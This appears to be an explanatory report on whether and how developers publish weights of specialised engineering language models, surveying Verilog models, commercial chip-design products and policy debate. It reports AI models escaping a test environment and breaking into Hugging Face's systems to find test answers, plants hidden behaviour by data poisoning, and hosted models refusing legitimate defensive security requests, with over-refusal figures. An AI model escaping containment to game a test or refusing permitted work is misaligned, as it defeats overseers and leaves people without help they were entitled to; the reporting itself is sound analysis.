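# Release policy for open-weight engineering language models

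## What it means to publish an engineering model's weights

An engineering language model is an AI model that generates text and is trained on the documents, code or designs of a technical field, such as chip design, mechanical design, nuclear engineering or process control. Its developers can keep it on their own servers and sell access to it, or they can let other people download it. Release policy covers whether to let others download the model, who can do so, on what conditions and after which checks. The choice needs care mainly because developers can release a closed model at any time but cannot take it back once others have downloaded it.

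People who download an open-weight model get a file of numbers called weights. The model splits text into short units called tokens, then uses the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text billions of times, adjusting the weights after each comparison to make the real text slightly more probable. A small model of the kind engineers often use has about 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

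### From a base model to a specialised one

Engineering teams rarely train a model from scratch, because they can start from a base model that somebody else has already trained. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) reports the computing time for a set of chip-design models that Nvidia built on Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight models. Pretraining the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 had taken 184,320 graphics-processor hours. Nvidia then continued the pretraining, still using next-token prediction, on a much smaller body of text drawn from its own hardware code and documentation. This took 2,620 hours, about 1.4% as much. Fine-tuning on questions paired with good answers, so that the model replies to a request instead of merely continuing it, took another 90 hours.

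*ChipLingo* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took the same route from Qwen3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team used more than 200,000 pages of technical documentation covering over 50 chip-design tools, and about 40,000 question-and-answer pairs developed from engineers' own queries. The 8-billion-weight model's score rose from 26.9% to 59.7%. The team wrote its own test and had another language model mark the answers, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution, but an increase this large is hard to attribute to the marking.

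Both teams also tried a cheaper method, the adapter. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the base weights frozen and stores the change separately. Where the base model has a 4,096-by-4,096 grid of weights W, the adapter might hold two thin grids, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the model computes with W + BA. The thin grids contain about 131,000 numbers against 16.8 million. An adapter is therefore a small file, useless without its base model, and it has less room for new knowledge. Li and colleagues compared the options on the same base:

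| Training of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 | Chip-tool questions (%) | Average of three general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 70.7 |
| Adapter | 46.8 | 67.1 |
| Some weights retrained, the rest frozen | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| All weights retrained | 61.0 | 63.3 |

Liu and colleagues had also found that adapters performed much worse than full training, and that making the adapter eight times larger helped only slightly. So a team that wants the best results in its field tends to end up with a complete, modified copy of somebody else's model.

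### What the holder of the weights can do

Anyone with the weights file, a suitable computer and some freely available software can run the model without using the developer's machines. This is much of the attraction for engineering firms. Liu and colleagues wrote that one advantage of a customised model was that Nvidia would not have to send confidential chip designs to an outside company.

Using a model requires hardware that can run it as well as a copy of its weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that running Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 took at least $200,000 worth of processors, whereas an 8-billion-weight model can run on a personal computer. For most specialised engineering models, then, publishing the weights comes close to letting everyone who wants the model use it.

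The holder can also change the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open weights for the White House in 2024, listed several ways to do this: fine-tuning on new data, storing the weights at lower precision, removing some of them, and merging several models into one. All of these need far less skill and computing than training from scratch. Further training can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, because that safeguard was learned in training and is stored in the same weights as everything else.

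### Open-weight and open-source

Developers often call such releases "open-source", which usually overstates how open they are. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI models in scientific work, uses "open-weight" for any model whose weights people can download or run locally. The term implies nothing about the training data, the code or the licence. Open-source software comes with its source code and a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, Meta's Llama models meet neither condition, because the licence restricts what users may do and Meta published the code for running the models but not for training them.

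Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) conclude in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot rebuild such a model. A more everyday problem with an engineering model is that users who cannot find out which manuals it was trained on cannot tell which version of a tool an answer reflects.

How much of a model a developer releases is separate from how easily people can get it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss model, describes weights and code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and entirely public training data. Users must still accept a usage policy before downloading the weights.

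### Five forms of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a seven-level scale from fully closed to fully open. The scale has no separate level for weights released under a negotiated licence or through gated access, though both are realistic options for a specialised model. The table below lists the forms of release from least to most open.

| Form of access | What the developer can see | What the developer can change | What the developer can revoke |
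|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use: customers send requests to the developer's servers | Requests and answers | The model, its filters and its usage limits, at any time | Any account, or the whole service |
| Hosted fine-tuning: customers also train their own version there | Requests, answers and training runs | The same, although customers' training can weaken safeguards | Any account and any customer's version |
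| Licensed weights on the customer's own machines | Who the customers are, and what the contract makes them report | Later versions only, which customers may decline | The legal right to use the model |
| Gated download | Which accounts asked and which got in | Later versions only | An account's future downloads |
| Open download | Little beyond a count of downloads | Later versions only | The original download page |

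A model's host has almost complete control over it. Solaiman and colleagues write that the host can monitor and rate-limit use, block a user, or swap the model without telling anyone. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case in which Anthropic banned accounts that were misusing its Claude models. The company could do this partly because all use of Claude runs through systems it oversees.

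That control can leave customers without a model they depend on. OpenAI plans to retire its GPT-5 model on 11 December 2026, six months after giving notice. An engineering team that fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's platform can use it only until OpenAI retires the base model. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on the self-serve platform.

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers much of what they want from open weights. Thinking Machines, which runs such a service, concedes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that hosted fine-tuning lets a misuser get further than plain hosted use would. It argues that the provider can still monitor use, keep guardrails in place and cut off users' access.

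A developer loses the most control in moving from hosted fine-tuning to licensed weights, because after that it has mostly legal remedies and few technical ones. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes a developer that uses several forms of release at once. Anyone can download the 5-billion-parameter model, while the 10- and 27-billion-parameter models are available as a hosted service or, in select cases, as licensed weights for organisations that pass a review of their deployment, security and policies. The review establishes whom the developer can hold to the contract, but it does not let the developer see what happens on the customer's machines.

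A gate on a model hub is a lighter version of the same idea. On Hugging Face, the largest hub, the publisher of a gated model can approve requests individually or automatically, see all users with access, and withdraw access from any of them, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Withdrawing access prevents further downloads from that account but doesn't delete the copy the user already has. An approved user can also pass the file on to others. Meta shared its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but the weights leaked online in March 2023, a case that NTIA cites.

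### Why nobody can undo an open release

Özcan and colleagues write that open weights "come with no undo button". A hub can delete a model's page, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misusers, but determined people will find a re-upload or a copy on somebody's disk. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that works without a central host, so there was no page to delete.

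NTIA also notes that takedown requests have more effect on large or heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres, where there is a company to send the request to. There is no such company when a small engineering model runs on an engineer's workstation.

Correcting published weights is as hard as recalling them. Li and colleagues found that continued pretraining had damaged their model's use of reference documents. Supplying the right document raised the base model's score by 7.3 points but lowered the newly trained model's score by 5.5. More training repaired this. If they had published the intermediate version, they could have posted the repaired one beside it, but every existing copy would have kept the fault until its owner replaced it.

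This permanence also helps engineers reproduce old work. A local copy never changes, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, so an engineer can run the identical model years later, when a hosted service may already have retired it.

### Dual use, uplift and marginal risk

"Dual use", a term that recurs in arguments about release, means that the same capability can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a model might turn a drawing of a metal bracket into instructions for a milling machine. A repair shop can use it to replace a broken part, and a counterfeiter can use it to copy a patented one. Training cannot easily allow one use and prevent the other, because the machining is the same.

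Uplift is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the other means available. If 50 in 100 beginners can machine a bracket that fits using textbooks, web search and ordinary design software, and 70 can do it with the model, the uplift is 20 in 100. But if 65 can already do it with an older open model that is free to download, the uplift over that model is 5 in 100. Both figures are correct, so the reader of any uplift study needs to know which comparison the researchers made.

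Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what existing models, books and tools already make possible. An estimate starts with the uplift of 5 measured in the test, and also requires knowing how many counterfeiters lack a skilled machinist and how much harm a fake bracket does. If all counterfeiters already employ machinists, even an uplift of 20 adds almost no harm.

NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk but warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. It also acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so their evidence describes the baseline and is much less informative about the next release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the problem that small increases can add up. If four releases each add 5 to the previous figure, each increase looks negligible, but together they raise the beginners'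 figure from 50 to 70.

### How a narrow model changes the question

Much of the debate about open weights concerns large general models, and some of its rules of thumb fit engineering models badly. Size is the clearest case, because a small model can be weak in general but strong in the one field that matters to the release decision. SAGE opens its smallest model and controls the larger ones more tightly, and NTIA gives models under 10 billion weights as an example of what falls outside its definition of a dual-use foundation model. Yet on chip-tool questions, Li and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model scored 59.7%, ahead of the 56.3% scored by DeepSeek-v3.2, a general model with 671 billion weights. Their 32-billion-weight version scored 70.0%, close to the 72.4% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was available only as a hosted service.

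Because these models take little compute to train, the effect of withholding the weights depends on whether the training texts are public. If they are, anyone with a few thousand processor-hours can make a similar model, so withholding the weights does little to limit access. If the texts are private, as Nvidia's design code was, the weights may be the only way for outsiders to get at what the texts contain, and the developer is in effect deciding whether to release the documents.

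When a model is built on an open base model, the base is already public, so the release adds only the difference that specialisation made, which for Li and colleagues was 33 points on chip-tool questions. The new developer is also bound by the base model's licence terms, and cannot assume that the base model's safety testing still applies. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning done without harmful intent weakened a model's safeguards, and standard tests did not detect the change. Liu and colleagues saw more obvious damage when they tried continued pretraining on the chat version of Llama 2, which damaged its instruction-following so badly that the result was useless for their purposes.

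The release decision also depends on the model's field. A model of nuclear process control calls for far more caution than a model of chip-tool manuals, even if both have the same base model, size and training cost, because of the harm a person could do with the knowledge it concentrates.

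## Which engineering models have been published, and on what terms

Much of the work on specialised engineering models concerns Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 102 papers from 2020 to 2025 and identifies 34 models trained specifically to write Verilog. Researchers had put the weights of 19 of the 34 online. Other engineering fields offer only a handful of cases.

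### The 34 Verilog models

Most of the teams started from a model already trained to write software. According to Yang and colleagues, 11 of the 34 Verilog models were built on DeepSeek-Coder, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, nine on Alibaba's Qwen coding models and eight on Meta's Code Llama. The other six were built on general models, such as Meta's Llama or the much smaller GPT-2 and Phi-1.5B. All the base models have public weights, including those used by teams that kept their own Verilog models private.

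A model counts as open on this list if it has a download address. The list gives no licences, so it shows how many models an engineer can download but not how many a company may build into a product. Five of the 19 addresses are shortened links, which hide their destination and stop working if the shortening service closes. Some entries are also questionable. For example, Yang and colleagues mark both the data and the weights of the OpenRTLSet project as closed, while the title of *OpenRTLSet* (2026) describes its dataset as fully open-source.

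The same review lists which teams published their training data. Matching that list against the list of models gives these totals:

| | Training data public | Training data withheld | Data not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights public (19 models) | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Weights withheld (15 models) | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Most teams that publish either their weights or their training data publish both. AutoVCoder, PyraNet and RTL++ released their training data (about a million samples for AutoVCoder and 692,000 for PyraNet) but not their weights. Fear of misuse is unlikely to be the reason, since others can use the public data to rebuild a fine-tuned model cheaply. CodeV, DAVE and GEMMV released their weights but not their data, perhaps because the data took a lot of work to collect and the teams wanted to use it again.

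DeepRTL was withheld, possibly because its training data combined public code from GitHub with proprietary industrial designs, which the weights might have exposed. Nvidia published VerilogEval, a benchmark that other teams still use to compare their models, but withheld the Verilog model and training data from the same 2023 paper.

Later teams have built on data that others published. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released the RTLCoder model along with 27,000 training examples. The VeriCoder team expanded part of that set and added a test for each circuit. In 2026 the InCoder-32B team planted realistic bugs in VeriCoder's circuits to make about 22,000 repair exercises.

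### Maestro and GPT-Synopsys

Cadence and Synopsys sell software that engineers use to design and check chips. In autumn 2026 they announced competing language models within four weeks of each other and made opposite choices about where the models would run.

Cadence built its suite, Maestro, partly on Nemotron, a family of open-weight models from Nvidia. The broadcaster CNA reported on 26 October that customers can run Maestro on Cadence's cloud, on any public cloud or entirely behind their own firewalls, and can fine-tune it on their own chip designs. Of the forms of access described earlier, this is closest to licensed weights. Cadence describes Maestro as a platform that Cadence manages, and promotes its security and the control it leaves to customers. Cadence also says that its best results in early tests were up to 30% higher quality than general-purpose models and up to five times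 better token efficiency, meaning that the model does the same work with fewer tokens. Only selected customers were due to get the first models, in the last quarter of 2026.

OpenAI will host GPT-Synopsys on its own infrastructure. *OpenAI, Synopsys team up to build GPT model for AI-powered chip design* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI licenses Synopsys's design tools under a multi-year agreement of 30 September so that the two companies can develop a model that operates the tools. Customers will buy the model, computing and tool licences as one bundle, and the companies will share the revenue. The companies say they will encrypt customers' data, will not train the model on it, and will let customers set how long it is kept. The announcement gave no release date or price, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*.

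Both offers address chip companies' worry that their unreleased designs will leak. A Maestro customer can keep its designs in-house, while a GPT-Synopsys customer gets encryption and contractual promises. The reported terms of both offers don't mention harmful uses of chip-design skill, and revenue looks like a better explanation of the difference than concern about misuse. OpenAI earns money when customers use models on its servers. Cadence earns most of its money from design tools, so it probably gains when customers' AI agents run those tools more often.

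The contrast is weaker than the two announcements suggest. Synopsys's own chip-checking agents, shown in July, run on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra (Synopsys, 2026). Paul Cunningham, a senior vice president at Cadence, told reporters that the company was pursuing open- and closed-weight models equally. A toolmaker that can swap models has less reason to care whether any particular one is open.

### InCoder-32B: industrial code and computer-aided design

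The broadest open release so far is *InCoder-32B* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 32 billion weights for chip design, programming graphics processors, the software inside small devices, compiler optimisation and 3D modelling. Beihang University in Beijing, the company IQuest Research and several other institutions built it. Unlike the Verilog teams, they trained from scratch, on 4,096 graphics processors, so no base model's licence applies. They collected code from public repositories, technical literature and the web, and filtered it by licence. They then fine-tuned the model on 2.5 million examples drawn from industrial coding tasks, checking candidate answers by running them through real engineering tools.

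InCoder-32B's results were strong in some fields and poor in others. On RealBench, which asks for working parts of real chips, its first attempt passed simulation 62.7% of the time, against 33.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic offers only as a hosted service, and 23.1% for the best of the other open-weight models. Some of that lead may come from familiarity, because RealBench takes its tasks from open-source designs and the team trained the model on public code. On tasks that required writing a whole system from scratch, only 10% of its first attempts compiled, against 41% for Claude. In 3D modelling, where the model writes a short program that builds the part, its programs ran 82% of the time and the shapes they produced overlapped the target by 53.5% on average, against 77% and 32.4% for Claude. On code for small devices it scored 35.2%, against 90.2% for GLM-5, a much larger open-weight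 model.

A month later, *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) described a version that reasons at length before it answers, and gave the same download address. Its reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, which wrote code, ran it through engineering tools and used the error messages to try again.

The model card for InCoder-32B on Hugging Face lists the weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive license that allows commercial use. A disclaimer on the Hugging Face page for a compressed copy warns that the model may generate incorrect or unsafe code, and that circuit designs and device software need expert review before deployment. "Unsafe" here means code that could break a machine, and the warning doesn't cover deliberate misuse. The only reason for publishing given in the paper's abstract is a research one, to set strong open-source baselines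 that other teams can measure their models against.

Smaller releases of the same kind continue. *iCoder-27B* is available to download from Hugging Face, where it is tagged for Verilog and GPU code. It uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

### Mechanical design and engineering standards

The strongest recent results in mechanical design come from a model that only a small group can use. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that two of its staff had used GPT-6 Astra to design a voice-controlled device in less than a week, including its case, circuit board and internal software. A contractor made a small batch of prototypes within a month. The design needed several rounds of revision to reach that stage because the model did not reliably allow for manufacturing limits, tolerances and assembly.

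On BenchCAD 2.0, which tests whether a model can reconstruct 3D parts and assemblies, an unreleased OpenAI model averaged 0.875, against 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI is testing these abilities with a few partners, including the carmaker Mazda and the racing team Chip Ganassi, and has invited engineering firms and makers of design software to apply. So far the partners mainly check whether the designs are good. The arrangement resembles the early stage of a commercial product. OpenAI has set no release date or price.

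The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has worked with the AI company Articul8 on a model for engineering standards. ASME writes codes for boilers and pressure vessels that many regulators require manufacturers to follow, and it earns money by selling copies. If anyone could download a model that reproduced the codes accurately, fewer firms would need to buy them. A standards body therefore has a commercial reason to keep control of such a model, even though anyone can buy the text.

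### Nuclear engineering

Precedents in nuclear engineering are few and modest. In 2021 researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built NukeLM from existing language models of the BERT type, which classify text but do not write it. They continued the pretraining on 1.5 million abstracts from the Department of Energy's database of scientific reports, then fine-tuned the model to decide whether a research article concerns the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium mining to spent fuel. Sorting papers this way helps analysts follow who is publishing nuclear research. NukeLM cannot answer questions about reactor design, so a developer can learn very little from it about the risk of publishing a modern model that could.

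In 2025 another team trained a small model from scratch on a single graphics processor, using a public textbook on the Canadian-designed CANDU reactor. The team wanted to show that a nuclear operator could build a model entirely on its own premises, so that sensitive plant data never left the site. The model learned the vocabulary but sometimes wrote incoherent sentences. It is an odd precedent for release, because the training text was public and the reason for keeping everything in-house applied to data that an operator might add later. An operator who trained a model on real plant records would have a much stronger reason to withhold the weights.

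### Genesis-Science-1 and the review of its data

In July 2026, the US Department of Energy chose open weights for Genesis-Science-1, a model that will learn from some of the large amount of unpublished technical material held by its national laboratories. The department announced the model jointly with Arcee AI (2026), an American company that develops open-weight models. Arcee will do the pretraining and later training, and the announcement does not name an existing base model. The early subjects include materials science, energy systems, large simulations and the modernisation of old scientific code, so the model covers both science and engineering.

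Arcee gives its reasons for open weights in more detail than any other maker in this survey. It says the department and its laboratories may need to run the model inside their own infrastructure, keep one version for years, adapt it to a narrow field, and avoid depending permanently on an outside company's service. Mark McQuade, Arcee's chief executive, also gave a national motive, saying that a country "cannot lead in AI if everything it leads in is closed." Arcee concedes that institutions holding the weights still need permissions, audit logs and other controls, which each must set up for itself.

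The programme does most of its checking before training. Material from the department's laboratories can enter only after it has passed the department's own release review, although the announcement does not explain what the reviewers look for. Outside contributors go through a separate process. They first submit only a description of what they have, with no scientific data, and state how others may handle it. Reviewers then consider five points:

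1. whether the material fits the scientific aims;
2. who holds the rights and how the material must be handled;
3. whether experts and tests are ready to support it;
4. whether it will work with the training system;
5. whether the programme selects it in the end.

Selected contributors then deliver the data. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) expects to open further rounds about every three months. It also invites other organisations to offer their own open-weight models, provided the models' origin is transparent.

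Reviewing the data first makes sense when the weights can't be recalled after release. But reviewers who clear documents one at a time may miss what a model could do by combining them, and training can also give it skills that no single document contains. Arcee's announcement describes tests in which scientists judged whether the model does sound scientific work, but it does not mention a misuse test of the finished weights. Anyone who copies this procedure for an engineering model would want to add one.

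### Physics models as a comparison

Some of the open engineering models that companies have promised are not language models. Luminary, a simulation company, has announced defence-related models in its SHIFT series and promised to release two of them openly. Nvidia's Apollo, announced in November 2025, is a family of open models for similar work. These models take a shape and operating conditions, such as a wing and an airspeed, and predict a physical result, such as the pressure on each part of the surface. Engineers use them in place of slow simulations.

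Such a model has a narrow range of inputs and outputs, so its maker can say fairly precisely what it does. It cannot explain a process or find a supplier. This makes the decision to publish it easier to reason about than it is for a language model, even where the subject is military. With SHIFT, a link to defence did not by itself stop a company from planning an open release. However, a promised release is weaker evidence than a model people have already downloaded, and Genesis-Science-1 was also only promised when Arcee and the department announced it.

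### Who publishes, who withholds and why

| Model | Maker | Base model | Access | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-32B | Beihang University, IQuest Research and others | None | Open download, Apache 2.0 | Strong open baselines for industrial code |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Arcee AI with the US Department of Energy | None named | Open weights, planned | Local use, fixed versions, no dependence on an outside service |
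| Maestro | Cadence | Nvidia's Nemotron, in part | Cadence's cloud, a public cloud or the customer's machines | Security and customer control |
| GPT-Synopsys | OpenAI and Synopsys | OpenAI's models | Hosted by OpenAI | A joint service with shared revenue |

Makers that want other people to build on their work, including most universities and public bodies, tend to publish their models. Those that charge for a specialised model usually keep it private. Nvidia does some of each, giving away Nemotron, a general model that other companies run on Nvidia's processors, while keeping its own Verilog model private. Cadence used Nemotron and sells a specialised layer on top of it. In chip design, at least, the general layer is often open, and companies expect to earn their money from the specialised layer.

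A developer may withhold weights to protect trade secrets because it trained them on confidential designs, which probably applies to DeepRTL. Trade secrets can also be a reason to share weights with a customer that refuses to send its own designs to somebody else's servers. Cadence could give such a customer the weights without publishing anything.

Preventing harmful use is rarely among the stated reasons. The review's list gives no reasons for the 15 withheld Verilog models, and some of those teams may never have got round to uploading a file. The nearest thing to a safety check in this group is the Department of Energy's review, which applies to the documents. The lack of stated safety reasons does not show that engineering models are harmless, or that their makers considered the question and dismissed it. A developer that judged a model too dangerous to publish might well never announce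 it, and a survey of papers and press releases would not find it.

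## The case for publishing and the case against

Few makers of engineering models explain their release decisions in terms of possible harm, so most of the public argument about open weights concerns much larger general models. That argument intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that its debut triggered an industry campaign against restrictions. Some arguments from both the campaign and its critics also apply to an 8-billion-weight model for chip tools.

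### The July 2026 letter and the replies to it

Signatories of the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July and hosted by Microsoft, ask US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, which they say widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control over their own data. They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. According to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence became news.

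The signatories include Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which all sell engineering software. Signing commits them to very little, since Cadence offers Maestro only to customers and OpenAI will host GPT-Synopsys on its own servers. A company can support open base models and still keep the products it builds on them proprietary.

Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. He disputes the signatories' claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone make a weapon quickly while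 a defence would take years.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The libertarian Cato Institute thinks the greater danger at present is that government will favour closed models, harming innovation and liberty. The blogger Scott Alexander says he is neutral in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He doubts that open weights can last, but would rather wait for evidence of harm than put political effort into a ban now.

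Commercial interest explains some of this. Nvidia, which put the letter together, sells the processors that people run open models on. Anthropic sells hosted access and has never released an open-weight model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that private incentives can push a developer towards too much secrecy, because closed access protects revenue, or towards too much openness, because the harm from misuse falls on other people.

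| Who | Position on frontier models | What carries over to a small engineering model |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the letter | No premature restrictions; open models help defenders | Local control and low cost carry over well, the claim about defenders much less |
| Anthropic | Test every sufficiently capable model before release | A threshold based on general ability could exempt a small model that is strong in one hazardous field |
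| Manhattan Institute | Scheduled open releases after independent evaluation | The evaluation, and the worry about hidden flaws in a base model |
| Cato Institute | Government should not favour open or closed | Different tasks suit different forms of access |
| Scott Alexander | Wait for visible harm before restricting | Works only where early harm would be visible |

### Keeping confidential designs in-house

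Engineering firms' most common argument for open weights is local control. Most of the team that trained a small nuclear model on a reactor textbook works for the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation. Their paper, *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (Anwar, de Costa and colleagues, 2025), explains that a customer of a hosted service cannot fully see or control how the provider processes and stores its requests. Nuclear operating documents are too sensitive to send to such a service. A chip company has the same problem with an unreleased design.

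The best reply is that such a firm can get a copy of the weights without anybody publishing them. A supplier can license the weights to one customer, as Cadence does. The firm can also fine-tune an open general model behind its own firewall. So the need for confidentiality is a strong argument for good open base models, and a weaker one for publishing any particular specialised model.

Publication especially helps small organisations, because a university laboratory or a ten-person machine shop may have no one to negotiate a licence, and a supplier may not bother to offer one. The Ontario team's model was sometimes incoherent because it lacked a good starting point. An open base model running on the same premises would have kept the data just as private.

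### Inspecting and reproducing the work

Publishing the weights lets outsiders check whether a model does what its developer claims and study its internal workings, which a hosted service does not expose. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list both benefits in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work for Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, but they concede that weights alone do not let anyone reproduce the training. That also takes the data and code. Most Verilog teams that published weights also published their training data, so the argument that publishing allows outside checking is stronger for their models than for most large models.

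Engineers may not be able to find hidden flaws in an open-weight model by inspecting it. The Manhattan Institute cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, and considers it very hard, perhaps impossible, to verify that a model has none. It also cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. The institute knows of no public evidence that a state has planted such a flaw in a Chinese model. Still, most Verilog models are built on a Chinese base model, and engineers who download one cannot tell from the weights what the base learned.

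A fixed copy of a model is easier to test than a hosted service. For a specialised model, useful inspection is fairly modest. Another laboratory runs the model on a public benchmark and reports whether it gets the same score.

### Dependence on one vendor, and cost

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop non-Americans using its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone because screening every user was too complicated, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Access resumed on 1 July. An engineering team that had built its checking process around one of these models would have suddenly lost access to it, while a local copy of an open model would have kept working.

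But a local copy protects only the version already downloaded. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* discusses a Reuters report that China's Ministry of Commerce had met leading AI companies about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. At the time, Chinese companies supplied nearly all the up-to-date open models. A government can stop the next release even though it cannot withdraw published weights. A firm that always builds on one family of open models therefore still depends on its supplier, though having a local copy gives the firm much more time to find another.

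Companies pay 60–90% less for Chinese open-weight models than for American alternatives, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. The Manhattan Institute attributes the low prices to competition, since any company with servers can offer a public model and the price falls towards the cost of computing. A niche model for valve design may not attract any hosts. It saves money instead by being small enough to run on a machine an engineering firm already owns. The firm then has to install, test and maintain it, and for a small firm that labour could cost more than a subscription.

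Low running costs help attackers too. Commey reports UK AI Security Institute estimates that, at advertised prices, a simulated hacking exercise using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Hugging Face and GLM 5.2

The best-known example supporting the signatories' argument about defence came a week before they published. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, running on its own machines.

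Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this AI-assisted analysis with doing in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials it mentioned, inside the company. The hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, as Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, later reported. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. (Cato cites the incident in favour of open models but names Claude as the attacker.)

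People drew different lessons from the incident. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised open models for letting the team work "without asking anyone's permission" in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Sherman (2026) concluded in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of its defence. In its own, more restrained disclosure, Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable local model vetted and ready before an incident.

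One incident cannot show how often models refuse legitimate requests, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 2,390 legitimate requests from students who were defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, and 11.6% of the others. The open-weight model in the study, Meta's Llama 3.3, refused 6.6% of requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%. These figures count vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, and newer models may behave differently.

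Hosted providers partly address this by verifying defenders in advance and loosening the safeguards for them. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* describes such programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic and reports that some applicants get approval within a business day. Yet a security chief quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* complained after the incident that no leading provider offered investigators a way to get verified access. Perhaps the programmes existed but many people who needed them had not heard of them.

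Little of this transfers directly to a specialised model. GLM 5.2 is a large general model that rivals the leading hosted models, and no 8-billion-parameter Verilog model could have reconstructed the attack. The nearest engineering equivalent is a plant engineer who asks how a control system could fail and gets a refusal. A local model that answers would help both that engineer and someone planning to cause the failure. For critical infrastructure, Commey suggests a compromise in which the operator keeps a vetted model within its own systems and nobody has to publish it.

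### Permanence and removable safeguards

Almost everyone agrees with the objection that a release cannot be undone. This makes mistakes more serious, but it does not make a harmless model harmful. A team that waits six months and finds nothing wrong loses six months of benefit, whereas publishing too early is an error it cannot correct. Permanence is therefore mainly a reason to test before release, and to withhold a model at a lower level of risk than would be acceptable for a hosted service, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

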